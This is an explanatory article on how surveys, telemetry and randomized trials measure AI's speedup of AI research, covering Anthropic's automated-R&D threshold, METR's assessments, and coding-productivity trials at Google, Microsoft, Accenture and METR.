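# Surveys, usage data and randomized trials as measures of how much AI speeds up AI research

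## What AI research speedup means and how it can be measured

AI research speedup is how much AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and both the companies and outside researchers try to measure the effect. They survey staff, count activity in software logs, and run trials that randomly assign when people may use AI. The results often differ. In an early 2025 trial by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses AI capabilities and risks, developers felt faster with AI but were actually slower. Results differ partly because of measurement error and partly because "speedup" can refer to one programming task, a person's whole week, a company's research or the rate at which models improve. These quantities would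 differ even if measured perfectly.

### Why companies and outsiders want the figure

The speedup figure indicates how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. If models help build better models, which then help more, progress could reinforce itself, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants worried mainly that researchers would oversee less of the work as AI took over more of it, and that everyone would have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Companies also tend to use new models internally before releasing them, so a large acceleration could happen inside a company with few outward signs.

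The participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary evidence. They still wanted the data, which outsiders now get almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the rate of progress determines how quickly risks grow, and that outsiders struggle to see it because most of the research happens inside the companies.

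Anthropic has also tied a risk threshold to the figure. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company will consider the threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

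- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

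Doubling here means two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power grows 3x in a normal year and algorithms become 3x more efficient, for a combined gain of 9x. A year at double the pace would then bring 9 × 9 = 81x. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy in April 2026 because readers could interpret the earlier text as meaning either one.

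Through the second half of 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In July Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR added that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

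On November 10 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On November 9 it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic only expects can meet the threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its investigators found most informative.

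### Without AI, compared with what?

Every speedup figure depends on what the same people would have done over the same period without AI. Nobody observes this counterfactual directly. Uplift is a person's or group's output with AI divided by their output in the counterfactual. An uplift of 2x means AI doubled output, 1x means it had no effect, and anything below 1x means it reduced output.

The smallest unit for measuring uplift is a single task. If a bug takes two hours to fix by hand and one hour with AI, the uplift on that task is 2x. The uplift across all of a person's work is usually lower, because AI doesn't speed up some activities. If AI doubles someone's speed on tasks that take up 20 hours of a 40-hour week and doesn't affect the rest, they can finish the same work in 30 hours, an uplift of 1.33x. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, under which the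 time spent on the unaffected parts of a process limits the overall speedup.

A company's research also depends on factors such as how long experiments wait for computing power, how teams divide the work, and what AI agents do with little supervision. The highest level is the overall pace of AI progress, meaning how fast models improve. This pace depends on computing power as well as researchers' labor. Anthropic's doubling threshold applies at this level.

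Figures for different levels can look very inconsistent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before. In the same article, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12x. The two numbers also have different baselines. The employees compared their productivity with what they imagined it would be without AI. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress in an earlier period, which began in March 2024 according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Companies already used AI in their research during that earlier period, so the 1.9x does not compare research with AI to research without it.

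### Four notions of uplift at a company

Even for a single company, "productivity uplift" has several meanings. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took up the problem after Anthropic had published a 4x figure for its model Mythos Preview without making clear what it referred to. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes four notions:

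- Serial labor acceleration is the factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. At 4x, every employee would get through four hours of work in each hour, meetings and thinking included.
- Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to grow, in people with similar skills and knowledge but no AI, to be as well off.
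- Current-work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI is, for instance, the fraction of lines of code that AI wrote.

Serial acceleration speeds up research much more than the same factor of parallel acceleration, because some research steps must follow one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a robot factory that wants to produce each robot faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The share of work done by AI is even harder to interpret. If AI writes 90% of the code, people are not necessarily ten times as productive, because they may spend their days explaining to the AI what to write, or the code may matter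 little.

Greenblatt also offers a rough way to get from a company's labor to the overall pace of progress. He assumes that progress in AI research and development (R&D) is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is serial labor acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15x as fast. Research of this kind drives only about two-thirds of AI progress, on his estimate, and the remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The overall pace is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. A doubling would take a serial labor acceleration of roughly 5.3x.

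The exponents are one forecaster's judgement, and he considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too. With those values, the same 4x yields an overall pace of about 1.3x, well short of Anthropic's threshold, or about 2.1x, which passes it. Other estimates of the speedup needed to double the pace are higher. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to require about 8x, and a remark by Anthropic would imply about 40x if "productivity uplift" meant serial labor acceleration. Even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps a company's staff would therefore leave the pace of progress very uncertain.

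### Speed and value

Current-work acceleration concerns speed, while serial labor acceleration concerns how well off the company is, which is closer to value. METR (2026) worked out the difference between speed and value for individuals in a May note on how AI changes which tasks people choose. Speed uplift is how many times longer a given set of tasks would take without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it.

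AI makes some tasks faster, and people then do more of them, including tasks nobody would have done by hand. Because of this task substitution, a speed uplift depends on which set of tasks one picks. METR separates "old tasks", those a person would do without AI, from "new tasks", those the person chooses when AI is available. In one of its examples, an engineer writes documents and pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer spends half of each day on each activity, both before and after AI, and the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

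Without AI, an engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests in an eight-hour day. With AI, the same output takes 4.8 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67x. The engineer uses the full day with AI to produce 4 documents and 4 pull requests, which would have taken 24 hours by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 3x. The value of the day's output rises 2.24x. METR expects the increase in value to generally fall between the two speed figures. The old-task figure leaves out what the engineer gains by shifting towards work that AI has sped up. The new-task figure counts all the hours the new work would have taken by hand, as if someone would have been willing to spend them.

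That ordering holds for people who divide their time to get the most value from it and who judge correctly where AI helps them. METR concedes that the ordering can reverse when people misjudge their own speedup or use AI on a task today to learn for tomorrow. Its staff call work a "Cadillac task" if someone takes it on only because AI has made it quick and it adds far less value than the hours saved would suggest. Speed can also understate the value AI adds, when AI lets someone do a more valuable task that was previously out of reach.

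Calculating a gain from how people divide their time can mislead in a similar way. Cunningham (2025) examines a common shortcut, which multiplies the share of time a task takes by its speedup minus one. If tasks can substitute for one another, the shortcut understates the gain when it uses time shares from before AI and overstates it when it uses shares from after AI. If the tasks are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, these errors are reversed.

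### Converting the units

Some studies report a change in the time a task takes, and others report a multiple of speed. Dividing the old time by the new time converts the first measure to the second. A task that takes 19% more time with AI takes 1.19 times as long, so the person works at 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 times the original speed. A task that takes 20% less time takes 0.80 times as long, so the speed is 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 times the original. In ordinary speech, "20% faster" can mean either 20% less time or 1.2 times the speed, which saves only 17% of the time.

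Speedup multiples rise increasingly fast as the share of time saved grows. Saving 80% of the time is a 5x speedup, and saving 90% is a 10x speedup. Averaging these multiples across tasks can overstate the overall speedup. Suppose two tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI makes one 10x as fast but doesn't change the other. The average multiple is 5.5x, but the total time falls only from 120 minutes to 66, which is a 1.8x speedup.

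### What each method observes

Surveys, polls and interviews collect self-reports, which are people's own estimates of what AI does for their work. Respondents have to imagine the counterfactual, their work without AI. Anyone who uses the answers must assume that people can imagine this with some accuracy, that they answer the question asked rather than a related one about speed, and that those who reply resemble those who don't. METR tried to reduce the risk of people answering the wrong question in its 2026 survey of speed and value. It considers people's trouble with complex quantitative questions the most severe weakness of the method. Surveys are still cheap and easy to run inside a company, and they can cover its unreleased models.

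Telemetry consists of records that tools produce automatically, such as merged code, tokens used (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), agent running time and conversation transcripts. It covers many people and tasks and does not rely on memory. But the logs contain only what happened, so an analyst needs another source for the counterfactual (what would have happened without AI), such as last year's output or an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. The analyst must also assume that a unit of activity is worth as much as it used to be. Selection effects, which are systematic differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out, are common because people turn to AI most readily for the tasks where it helps them most, so a log of AI use overrepresents those tasks.

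A randomized trial uses chance to decide which people or tasks may use AI, so that on average the groups differ only in whether AI is allowed. Suppose a developer lists 40 tasks and a coin toss decides whether each one is done with or without AI. Hard, tedious or unfamiliar tasks are equally likely to land in either group, and so are tasks that differ in ways nobody thought to record. Researchers can therefore use the tasks done without AI to estimate how long the others would have taken without it, instead of relying on someone's guess.

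Chance can still affect the result of a randomized trial, because one group may happen to get more of the hard tasks. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. When the interval for a speedup includes 1x, the data are compatible with no effect. Estimates from other methods can have intervals too. For example, METR's 1.9x for the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores has a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. These intervals reflect scatter in the data and do not widen if the tasks are unrepresentative or the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

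Trials therefore also rely on assumptions. Participants and the tasks they submit must resemble those outside the study, and the finished work must be of similar value in both groups. METR (2026) had problems with each of these assumptions in a later trial, in part because developers had come to expect a lot from AI. Trials are also expensive, and they could become more so as AI improves, since somebody has to do the tasks without it.

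### One week, four answers

These measurements can differ widely even if nobody makes a mistake, as a hypothetical example shows. In a week without AI, a researcher spends 20 hours on ten core coding tasks and 20 hours on other work, such as reading, planning and meetings. With AI, the core tasks take 10 hours, and she spends the 10 hours saved on 20 minor coding tasks, such as making small charts and tidying scripts. Each minor task would have taken 5 hours by hand and is worth a tenth as much as a core task. The other work doesn't change and is worth as much as the ten core tasks together.

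| Measurement | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomized trial: hours for the ten core tasks | 20 | 10 | 2x |
| Telemetry: coding tasks finished | 10 | 30 | 3x |
| Survey on time saved: hours needed for everything she did this week | 140 | 40 | 3.5x |
| Total value, in core tasks | 20 | 22 | 1.1x |

The survey figure is the largest because the minor tasks would have taken 100 hours by hand. With 20 hours for the core tasks and 20 for the other work, her 40-hour week would have taken 140 hours without AI. Her answer accurately describes current-work acceleration, but she would never have spent 100 hours on the minor tasks, which together are worth only two core tasks. Without AI, she could have matched the value of her week by working 44 hours.

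Her week also does not follow METR's ordering. Her old tasks, coding and other work together, now take 30 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.33x, but the value of her week has risen only 1.1x because she did not put the saved hours to their best use. If ten more core tasks had been waiting, each worth as much as one of the first ten, she could have finished them in those 10 hours, and the value of her week would have risen 1.5x. She would then have finished 20 coding tasks instead of 30, and the telemetry figure would have been 2x instead of 3x.

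## Randomized trials at Google and three other companies

In the summer of 2024, Google randomly assigned 96 of its full-time software engineers to do the same programming task with or without its own AI coding tools. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect at about 21%, with a wide margin of error. In another study, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave randomly chosen developers access to an AI assistant during their ordinary work and counted what they produced. Both studies were designed to measure effects on software development in general, not on AI research.

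### One task for 96 engineers

Participants in the Google trial had worked at the company for at least a year, knew the programming language C++ well and had some experience with the type of task. They filled in a questionnaire and took up to half an hour of training on the AI tools. Only then did random assignment split them into two groups of 48. One group switched on three AI features in Google's code editor, and the other switched them off:

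- AI Code Completion suggests the next line or lines while an engineer types.
- Smart Paste adjusts pasted code to fit its new surroundings.
- Natural Language to Code proposes an edit in response to a written instruction, which the engineer can accept or reject.

Participants had to build a service that records messages from a fictitious product to Google's internal storage. They started from ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and finished when all the tests passed. Paradis and colleagues wanted a task close to engineers' regular work that would fit into a lab session. They timed each engineer from the creation of a workspace to the last action in the editor, including time spent searching code and using debugging tools.

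Of the 96 engineers, 93 finished. They took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 minutes without it.

### Less time or more speed?

Those averages amount to 16% less time. The 21% comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of AI while holding other recorded differences between people constant. Here the model predicts the logarithm of an engineer's time from four things: whether they had AI, whether they code at least five hours a day, how senior they are, and in how many areas of their work they often use AI. With logarithms, effects become percentages, and a few very long sessions have less influence on the result. The coefficient for AI is −0.24, which converts to a percentage as follows:

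1 − e^(−0.24) = 0.21

An engineer with AI therefore takes 21% less time than a comparable engineer without it. Paradis and colleagues also call this a 21% increase in development speed, but their formula gives a reduction in time. The speed uplift is 1 / 0.79, or about 1.27x.

The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from −0.51 to 0.03, which corresponds to between 40% less time and 3% more, or a speed uplift between 0.97x and 1.67x. Because the interval includes zero, the 21% is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A simpler test that compares the two groups without adjusting for other differences is significant (p = 0.038, meaning that if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time). Paradis and colleagues rely on this test when they write that AI significantly shortened the work.

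The two results differ partly because chance put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group, 44% of engineers coded five or more hours a day, compared with 28% in the other group, and engineers who code that much were faster anyway. A model that leaves out coding hours and seniority estimates a saving of 26%. The paper also reports average log times of 4.6 with AI and 4.3 without, which would make the AI group slower. These two numbers are almost certainly swapped, since the average minutes and every regression show that the AI group was faster.

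### Engineers who code more

Engineers who reported coding at least five hours a day took 32% less time than those who coded less, after adjustment for AI use and the other factors in the model. This doesn't establish that AI helps them more, so Paradis and colleagues fitted another model that lets the effect of AI differ between the two groups. Its estimates imply that AI reduced the time taken by 35% for engineers who code at least five hours a day and by 13% for the rest.

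The standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is as large as the difference. Only about 35 of the 96 participants coded five hours a day or more, and the trial is compatible with AI helping them much more than the other participants, or less. The abstract calls the pattern "an interesting effect" without this caveat. Paradis and colleagues suggest that engineers had to spend a lot of time checking and editing what the tools wrote, which would favor people who work with code all day. They found no significant difference in AI's effect by seniority or by how often people already used AI.

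*How much does AI impact development speed?* acknowledges other limits. All participants worked at Google, and the researchers were evaluating their own team's tools. A task of under three hours with a clear endpoint lacks much of the complexity of real work, which often has no obvious solution. The researchers did not study code quality, as the conclusion notes, and they warn against assuming that an effect measured in the summer of 2024 will hold for other tools or at other times.

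### What a fixed task gains and loses

With a fixed task, both groups do the same work and have to pass the same tests, so the AI group cannot look faster by picking easier jobs, and task substitution is impossible. Differences between people remain, and at Google working time ranged from 4 minutes to more than four and a half hours, although everyone had the same instructions. Each Google engineer did the task only once, whereas METR's trials randomize tasks instead of people, so each developer works both with and without AI, but on different tasks.

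A trial with a fixed task uses that one task to represent all the others. A researcher's week includes deciding what to work on, waiting for experiments, interpreting results and returning to code they wrote last month, and a standard task includes almost none of this. Because the experimenters have already chosen the work, the trial also can't capture the value of AI in making a new kind of project possible, or the losses from using it where it doesn't help.

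The measured speedup can depend heavily on which task researchers choose. In 2022 Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers, recruited through a freelancing platform, to write a web server in JavaScript. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 56% less time (95% interval 21% to 89%) and on average guessed that they had gained about 35%. Taking 56% less time is a speed uplift of about 2.3x, far above Google's 1.27x. Paradis and colleagues had started from the web server task and looked for something more like a company's daily work, but they attribute the gap mainly to the participants, who were freelancers in one trial and Google employees in the other. The harder task could explain it just as well. The people, the task and the tool all changed between the two trials, so nobody can tell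 how much each contributed.

### Three companies and 4,867 developers

Developers at Microsoft, Accenture and the unnamed company, an electronics manufacturer, did their normal jobs during the trials. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) later analysed the companies' data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They measured completed tasks by the number of pull requests per week, using records from GitHub, where all three companies manage their code.

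Microsoft invited about half of its participants to sign up in September 2022, assigning some individually and others by team. Accenture began its trial in July 2023 at offices in Southeast Asia, where it trained the chosen developers and asked managers to encourage them. The unnamed company eventually invited everyone, in random order.

| Company | Developers analysed | How long access differed | Change in weekly pull requests among users | Standard error (percentage points) |
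| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,521 | about 8 months | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 316 | about 4 months | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed company | 3,030 | up to 6 weeks | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| All three | 4,867 | | +26.08% | 10.3 |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined result, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from roughly 6% to 46% more pull requests. Of the individual companies' results, only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero. Cui and colleagues weighted each company by the precision of its estimate, so Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight and the unnamed company, which supplied most of the developers, gets 6%. The total of 4,867 developers therefore makes the evidence look broader than it is.

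The estimates are imprecise because developers' output varies widely. Developers completed no pull requests in 63% of recorded weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. A separate trial at Accenture in April 2023 was abandoned when the company laid off 42% of the participants. From its incomplete data, Cui and colleagues estimate that AI reduced pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

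Newer and more junior staff at Microsoft seemed to benefit most. Developers with below-median tenure raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and the others by 8% to 13%, though these differences are not statistically significant either. Paradis and colleagues, however, had speculated that Google's senior engineers gained more. Neither study has enough data to show which pattern is real.

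### Access is not use

The companies randomized invitations to use Copilot, but they could not make people use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to about 43%. Soon afterwards, the company opened Copilot to the control group, whose members had heard about AI assistants and wanted one. At Accenture, take-up levelled off at around 60%, even with training and encouragement.

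The effect of access is the difference in output between developers who were invited to use the tool, including those who ignored the invitation, and developers who were not invited. The 26.08% is an estimate of the effect of use. Cui and colleagues calculated it by using the random invitation as an "instrument", something that changes whether people use the tool but doesn't otherwise affect their output. Suppose 100 developers receive an invitation, 40 of them start using the tool, and nobody in the control group does. If the invited group completes 10% more pull requests than the control group, and the 60 who ignored the invitation work as before, the whole gain must come from the 40 users, whose output has risen by about 10% / 0.4 = 25%.

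Comparing users directly with non-users is simpler but open to selection effects, because people choose whether to use a tool. Cui and colleagues also made this comparison, allowing for each developer's usual output. The bias can evidently go in either direction, since the direct comparison gave a gain of 7.6% at Microsoft, where the randomized comparison gave 27.4%, and 52.7% at Accenture, where the randomized comparison gave 17.9%.

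The effect of use applies to people who take up a tool when someone offers it, and may not hold for those who declined. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, because a week in which both groups use it equally provides little information about its effect. Without this weighting, the combined gain is 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1 points, and can't be distinguished from zero. They registered the study publicly only after the trials, so outsiders can't verify that they chose this method before seeing the results.

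A manager deciding whether to buy licences needs to know the effect of giving staff access, because some of them will leave the licences unused. The effect of using AI matters more for estimating how much it contributes at a company where nearly everyone already works with it. Google's trial comes closer to measuring the effect of use, because participants had instructions to switch the features on and use them.

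### Random assignment with logged outcomes

A trial can randomize who gets AI and use telemetry to measure the results. At the three companies, the developers who weren't invited to use AI served as a comparison group, which logs alone don't provide.

Random assignment does not make the number of pull requests a good measure of value. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within an organisation because colleagues share conventions about it. But an AI assistant could change those conventions, or lead people to submit minor changes they would once have skipped. The measured effect also depends on the measure used. In the same trials, commits, which are smaller saved changes, rose by 14%, and builds, in which a developer compiles the code to see if it works, rose by 38%. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge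 that some developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to find the errors. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of studies on AI coding assistants, counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study uses about five.

The Google and three-company estimates are almost identical when both are written as multipliers. Google's engineers worked 1.27 times as fast, and Copilot users completed 1.26 times as many pull requests. Paradis and colleagues treat the two findings as consistent, which they are, but the intervals are so wide that quite different results would also have been consistent. The estimates also measure different things, speed and output. A developer who codes 27% faster for half the week and spreads the saved time evenly over all their work gets only about 12% more done. They would have to spend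 all the saved time on more coding to complete 27% more pull requests.

### Tools from before coding agents

These trials tested an earlier generation of tools. Copilot's completions and Google's three features respond only when a programmer types, pastes or asks, whereas later coding agents can work through a task on their own, running commands and tests and correcting their mistakes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) reviewed the main productivity studies, including the one by Cui and colleagues, and classed all the tools in them as first-generation completion or chat assistants. The share of its code that Google attributes to AI has also risen, from about a quarter in October 2024 to 75% by 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

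Neither Google nor any other large developer appears to have published a newer internal randomized trial of how such agents affect its engineers' output. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google refined two assistants inside the editor, one that completes code and one that edits it from written instructions. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports another randomized trial, from the early Copilot period, which gave some engineers at a large software company Copilot for three weeks and compared them with colleagues who had never used it. According to a later review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the trial found no significant change in merged pull requests.

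The closest thing to a newer internal result also comes from Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft and studied its introduction of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Engineers who adopted one in the first full week of January merged about 24% more pull requests over the next four months than the researchers estimate they would have without it, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The study was not randomized. The researchers predicted the adopters' output from that of engineers who never used either tool, so the estimate would be wrong if, for instance, adopters were working on products that were about to ship. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as they should have.

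The 24% also has a different baseline from the 26.08% of Cui and colleagues. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their editors for years by 2026, so the 24% is an estimate of what agents added to the AI tools they already had.

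## METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers felt faster and were slower

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks in their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks were real work, unlike those given to Google's engineers, and METR measured how long they took instead of counting pull requests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

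METR told recruits that it particularly wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research. The trial itself measured maintenance work on established software, though at least 40 of the tasks came from machine-learning libraries.

### Real work, listed before the coin toss

METR recruited through its own contacts, online forums and GitHub. It wanted regular contributors to large, mature projects, and the 16 participants had on average worked on theirs for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects include the machine-learning library scikit-learn and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, and they average 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each of them went through the same steps:

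1. They listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where they could.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and most also rated how familiar they were with that type of task.
3. METR assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI forbidden" with a simulated coin toss.
4. They worked through the tasks in any order, usually recording their screens, and submitted the code for review as they normally would.
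5. They noted how long they had actively worked on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

Developers listed their tasks before METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on, so AI could not influence which tasks counted. METR also measured the time for the whole task, so splitting one change into two pull requests would not have made a developer look more productive, as it would have at the companies that tested Copilot.

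When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files and run commands. They mainly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models that were among the best for programming when most of the work took place. METR trained each developer in a 30-minute call, until they could get the agent to change a file in their own project and undo the change. When AI was forbidden, developers could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete, but they could use search engines.

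The trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is close to the effect of using it. Developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the 44 recordings of tasks where it was allowed. METR also found three cases of developers using AI in the 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, at least one of them apparently by accident.

### How the forecasts correct for difficulty

Random assignment resulted in 136 completed tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but they also seem to have been slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-forbidden tasks. Chance can easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.28), but it makes AI look worse than it was in a simple comparison of averages.

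Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient δ reflects how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, α is a constant, and ε is the variation that the model leaves unexplained. The effect of AI is β, estimated at about 0.17, which converts to a percentage in the same way as in Google's trial:

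e^0.17 − 1 ≈ 0.19

Suppose a developer expects one task to take two hours without AI and another to take one hour. The coin toss allows AI on the longer task, which takes 2.4 hours, and forbids it on the shorter one, which takes one hour. The task with AI took 140% longer, mostly because it was a bigger task to begin with. Relative to the forecasts, it took only 20% longer. The regression makes this kind of comparison across all 246 tasks at once and estimates from the data how much weight to give the forecasts.

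This works even if the forecasts are inaccurate. Developers made them before the coin toss, so the assignment couldn't affect them, and bad forecasts would only have made the estimate less precise. The forecasts were fairly informative, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

If tasks forecast to take 9% longer do take 9% longer, adjusting for difficulty alone reduces the 34% to about 22%. Much of the remaining difference between 22% and 19% probably arises because logarithms give very long tasks less weight. The 19% also depends on the assumption that unexplained variation is similar with and without AI. If AI occasionally leads a developer into a very long dead end, total working time could rise by more than 19%.

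### What people expected and what happened

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the trial and the projects, and offered most of them up to $50, and the rest up to $100, for an accurate prediction.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes by hand | Speed uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
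| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes | 1.6x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes | 1.6x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes | 0.84x |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time, or a speed uplift between 0.98x and 0.72x, so the result is barely statistically significant. A stricter calculation that accounts for random variation among developers as well as among their tasks gives a somewhat wider interval.

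The trial provides much stronger evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit than that AI slowed them down. The measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, but about five from the 20% time saving that developers believed in, ignoring the uncertainty in their average estimate. Even if AI had made no difference to their speed, they would still have overestimated its benefit.

Several checks gave results similar to the main estimate. METR had assigned the first 25 tasks by a different random procedure, and without them the slowdown is 20%. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues filled in the missing time with averages. Under extreme assumptions about those tasks, the slowdown is 14% at one end and 23% at the other. Measured by the length of screen recordings, the slowdown is 25%, compared with 24% by developers' own time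 records for the same tasks, so it doesn't depend on which of the two measures is used.

### The gap between belief and measurement

The exit survey asked developers how much AI had changed the time they needed for the tasks in the study. They entered 2 if it had made them twice as fast, 1 if it had made no difference and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. The survey and the experiment thus cover the same people, tasks and quantity. Most surveys about AI speedup have no matching measurement, so nobody can tell how wrong the answers are.

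The developers had recorded how long each task took, but they couldn't observe how long it would have taken under the other condition. A typical participant had around eight tasks with AI allowed and eight without, which took anywhere from minutes to hours, and could hardly have worked out a 19% effect from those times. That explains why individual answers would be inaccurate, but not why the average was so far off in one direction.

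The developers seem to have learned little from using AI about how it affected their speed, since their average estimate of the speedup only moved from 24% beforehand to 20% afterward. Their later answers may largely have repeated their earlier expectations. The experts' forecasts fit this explanation, because they were even further off despite the experts having no memories of the tasks to mislead them.

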